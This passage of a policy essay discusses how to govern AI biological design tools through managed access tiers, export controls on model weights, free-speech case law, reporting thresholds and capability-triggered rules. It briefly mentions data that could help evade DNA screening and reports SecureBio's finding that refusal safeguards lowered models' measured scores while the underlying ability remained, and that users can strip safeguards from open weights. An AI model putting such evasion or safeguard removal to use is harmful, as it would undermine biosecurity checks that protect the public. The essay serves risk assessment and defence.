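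A developer who becomes worried about an old tool could restrict downloads instead of deleting it. NTI notes that Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, lets developers require users to register and agree to a licence before downloading. Adding this requirement later wouldn't affect existing copies, but the developer would learn roughly who the honest new users were.

Journals can make exceptions to their openness rules. *Science* published the study in which Microsoft's team tested DNA screening against AI-designed proteins. Some of the study's data and tools could help someone evade screening, and NTI reports that Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to put them under tiered access instead of posting them for everyone. This was possible because the team raised the problem before publication.

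A measure that still works after a tool has spread may have to be started before then, because it can take a long time to put in place. The new American policy on DNA screening needs almost a year to take full effect, and medical defences can take many years. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to a list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. If a government waits until a dangerous tool appears before starting this work, it may get these defences years after it needs them.

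A government should begin each measure early enough to meet its deadline, rather than work down the table from the top, because some measures with late deadlines take the longest to build. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI security, says in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast the capabilities will advance, but that the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now.

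RAND recommends building several layers of protection at once. Its August 2026 report, summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, sets out nine strategies. These range from managing access to tools and data to preparing hospitals and health agencies for an outbreak. The report treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attack looks less attractive if it is likely to fail. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. She worries more about open tools from universities than about drug companies' private tools, because the companies already restrict access.

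### Managed access under NTI's framework

Managed access means letting people use a tool only after checking their identity and purpose. NTI's framework, published in January 2026, makes these checks stricter as the risk rises, and stricter for users who want the full model (code, data and weights) than for those who only use it through an API.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who can have the full model | Who can use the API |
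|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A broad foundation model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Redesigns a gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

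To place a tool on this scale, a developer first considers how someone could misuse it. The rating then rises if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs very unlike anything in nature, or can work across many kinds of organism. NTI admits that nobody has settled on the best way to assign the levels, and most developers lack the resources for a full risk assessment.

The second row is stricter than it looks. Judging by NTI's example, a genome model such as Evo 2 belongs at level 2 or higher, so its developers should have given the weights only to users they had vetted instead of publishing them.

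For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the host checks an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a connection to a relevant institution or group. Users who need a reason for access must also give stronger proof of identity, perhaps through a video call or government identification, and show some link to the scientific community. For a specific project, the host may read the grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the plans. Many DNA companies make stricter checks than any of these when an order resembles a dangerous pathogen, often requiring a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

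NTI would also restrict what users do with the weights. A licence for a tool at level 3 or 4 should forbid users to share the tool, and a platform could let users work with the weights on its own computers without allowing downloads. A host that offers an API can also look for unusual patterns of use, though NTI says methods for doing this well are underdeveloped.

### Managed access at OpenAI

OpenAI, a well-funded company, runs such a system for GPT-Rosalind. It at first limited the model to approved business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Organisations had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in a secure environment. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

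By late November there were two tiers of access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited number of organisations can use. An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review to move up to Research.

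An applicant has to verify the organisation and describe the intended research. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates the model, and the organisation then gives access to approved individuals. Approval for one university laboratory doesn't cover the rest of the university, and customers can't build the model into a product for outsiders. OpenAI runs a separate programme, Rosalind Biodefense, for public-health teams and developers who work on defences such as early detection, so managed access can also give defenders a head start.

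Regulators can miss risks in the versions of AI models offered through trusted-access programmes. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies have mostly evaluated the biological risks of their standard releases and paid less consistent attention to versions for trusted users. If those versions have fewer safeguards, a reassuring test of the public version is little evidence that they are safe.

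### Applying managed access to released tools

OpenAI can enforce these rules because it never published GPT-Rosalind's weights. If the developers of an open protein design tool set up the same system three years after release, a person they turned away could get the weights from a colleague or another website. Monitoring would cover only people who chose to use the hosted version, and they would have little to hide.

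Managed access can still cover what people build from a released tool. If a laboratory fine-tunes an open protein model on new measurements of a dangerous virus, it produces weights that nobody else has. The laboratory can keep those weights under managed access from the first day, even though the original model is on thousands of computers. This may matter a good deal, since the original model may be fairly harmless without the new data.

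Rivera, whose white paper reflects the concerns of engineering biologists, thinks managed access is the wrong control for today's design tools. He argues that security experts have not said clearly which threats developers should guard against, so developers can't easily decide which tools to restrict or whom to trust with them. He also objects to the cost for academic groups and to scientists losing access to the weights.

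Rivera expects riskier tools in the near to medium term and wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to expand their computing facilities so that academics could host such tools there. This plan works only if the facilities are ready before the first tool that needs them. Otherwise, the tool's developers will have to choose between publishing it and withholding it, and their funders and journals will probably push them to publish.

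### Export rules and published weights

A government that wanted to restrict weights by law might start with export controls. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules for goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Under section 734.7, they generally don't cover unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example through posting on a public website.

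The section doesn't mention model weights, but weights that anyone can download and share seem to fit its definition. The Commerce Department evidently read it that way in January 2025, when it wrote a licence requirement for the weights of the largest AI models and excluded models with published weights. The requirement applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, far more than any specialised biological tool has used. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule.

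Because of the exception, a developer could apparently post controlled software publicly without a licence, even though sending it privately to a colleague in certain countries might require one. Export controls therefore do not restrict public release, which is where they would matter most for open weights.

Export controls may work better alongside managed access. If a licence forbids users to pass on a model's weights, the weights are not available "without restrictions", so they probably don't count as published. The Commerce Department could then control their export, though it would first have to decide which biological models need a licence and for which countries.

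It could also narrow the exception. Section 734.7 already has special rules for some published encryption software and for gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. The department could add the weights of certain biological models. Such a rule could deter Americans from posting new models, but would do nothing about copies abroad or foreign developers. It would also invite a free-speech lawsuit.

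Officials have far more power over a hosted model than over one that people have already downloaded. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable, and the company switched the model off worldwide in response. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

### Code as protected speech

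The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Courts have applied it to computer code in several cases, with different outcomes.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. It held that making him get a licence first was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and they said they were not ruling on all software. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but added that judges must consider what the code does when run.

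In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit reached the opposite result. A hacker magazine had posted a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

In the DVD case, the magazine argued that the order was pointless because the program was already all over the internet. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, admitted that this troubled him but issued the order anyway. He reasoned that if courts refused such orders once a program had spread, anyone who expected one would have an incentive to spread the program as widely as possible first. His reasoning suggests that courts would not automatically reject a late rule because a tool was already widely available, although its availability could still make the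 rule ineffective.

No appellate court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code in one respect, because they are billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read as an argument. But scientists study weights to learn how a model works, and publishing them is part of how they share results. The paper and source code that come with a model would have stronger protection.

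If a court followed *Corley*, it would ask whether the government was regulating what the weights do, whether it had an important reason, and whether the rule burdened much more speech than necessary. A rule for models that had failed a specific safety test would probably be easier to defend than a general requirement to get permission before publishing anything in protein design. Good evidence of danger would help the government in court as well as in Congress, so this is another reason to pay for testing early.

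The First Amendment doesn't bind private organisations. A journal can refuse a paper, and a hosting site can delete a model. These decisions may be unwise, but they don't raise the constitutional questions that a government ban would.

### The reporting threshold and its repeal

The United States briefly had a reporting rule with a special threshold for biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies would have had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model did in safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

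Rivera shows that the biological threshold was a poor match for the risk. Google DeepMind's structure predictor AlphaFold 3 took about 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train, just over the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took about 2.14 × 10^20, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Rivera thinks designing proteins could create more hazards than predicting their structures, but the rule would not have covered RFdiffusion. Even AlphaFold 3 might not have been covered, because the order referred to sequence data and the model also learned from protein structures.

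More computation doesn't reliably produce a better biological model. Rivera cites ProteinGym, a public set of tests for predicting how mutations affect proteins. GEMME ranked tenth of the 72 models with reported scores on one part of it. It has a handful of parameters but scored higher than some much larger protein language models.

The order also covered companies but not universities, so its main value for biology might have been early warning about a few very large models.

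President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require developers of biological design tools to report large training runs or test tools before release. The June 2026 executive order offers a voluntary review of frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models starting at 10^26 training operations and sets no lower threshold for biology. GovAI notes that European Union law requires companies to assess and reduce the biological risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but this duty doesn't cover most design tools.

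### Rules that wait for a measured capability

A legislature can pass a rule that takes effect only when a model shows a specified ability, rather than restricting models now or waiting for a disaster. Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Such a rule would address part of Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators would decide what the trigger sets off while few people had anything to lose, and the rule would restrict nobody until there was evidence of danger.

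Much depends on the wording of the trigger. Rivera takes two examples from the National Academies: models that can infer from sequence data how transmissible or harmful a pathogen is, and models that can generate new viruses able to replicate. Read literally, the second trigger would already have gone off when AI-designed bacteriophages replicated, even though those viruses infect only bacteria. If officials limited it to viruses that infect people, evaluators would have to rely on harmless stand-ins.

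Officials would also have to set the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, a score of 80 is dangerous, and the best new tools gain 10 points a year. If a government needs 18 months to write a rule and put it into effect, it has to start when tools reach 65. If the rule is already law and needs only three months to take effect, the trigger can be 77.5. Passing the law in advance therefore lets officials leave more of the harmless tools unrestricted. If the test can be wrong by 5 points, they should set the trigger 5 points lower in either case.

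A test can also give a falsely low score. SecureBio found that some newer language models scored worse than older ones from the same family on its index of biological capabilities, because their developers had added safeguards that made them refuse risky tasks. The newer models still had the underlying ability. Users can remove the safeguards from a tool with open weights, so evaluators should measure what it can do without them.

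RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated successor to the Global Risk Index that could help spot new tools that come close to a trigger. RAND intends for it to eventually search the web for new biological tools in near-real time, using a language model to analyze their technical descriptions and help experts decide which to review first. RAND plans to give the public summaries and trusted governments detailed assessments and early alerts. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tool, though it says the result will not be a safety certificate.

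The observatory's alerts would often come too late to restrict the tool that prompted them, because it can only find a tool after someone has described it publicly, when its weights may already be public. The alerts would be more useful for later tools. If RAND gave a new kind of model its highest rating in January, a funder could require extra review of proposals for similar models in March.

RAND's ratings would need some changes before a law relied on them. The original index counted availability as well as capability, so a dangerous private tool might get a lower rating until its developer released it, when a restriction would lose most of its effect. A law should use capability alone to decide which tools to restrict.

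SecureBio says that policymakers still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and what should happen next. Rivera proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, define the thresholds with scientists and companies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would then apply them to federally funded research through the existing policy on dangerous experiments. Private developers would face the same thresholds, but the Commerce Department would oversee them and could require them to report and submit to testing.

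Other countries may build their own testing bodies. The Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A body like this could run the tests, but it should not have the final say on a threshold that might restrict its funders.

The work is probably best divided among separate bodies. The legislature would set the consequences in advance, an independent group such as RAND would monitor the field, a government laboratory would run the tests, and a named official would declare whether a model had crossed the threshold. Developers would press that official to wait for more evidence, so the law could make the restriction start automatically, say 60 days after a positive test, unless the official published reasons to stop it.

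The law would also need a default in case nobody does the technical work. California's rule for 3D printers may never take effect, because it depends on a standard that nobody is obliged to write. A trigger for biological tools would have the same weakness if Congress passed it without paying anyone to develop the tests.
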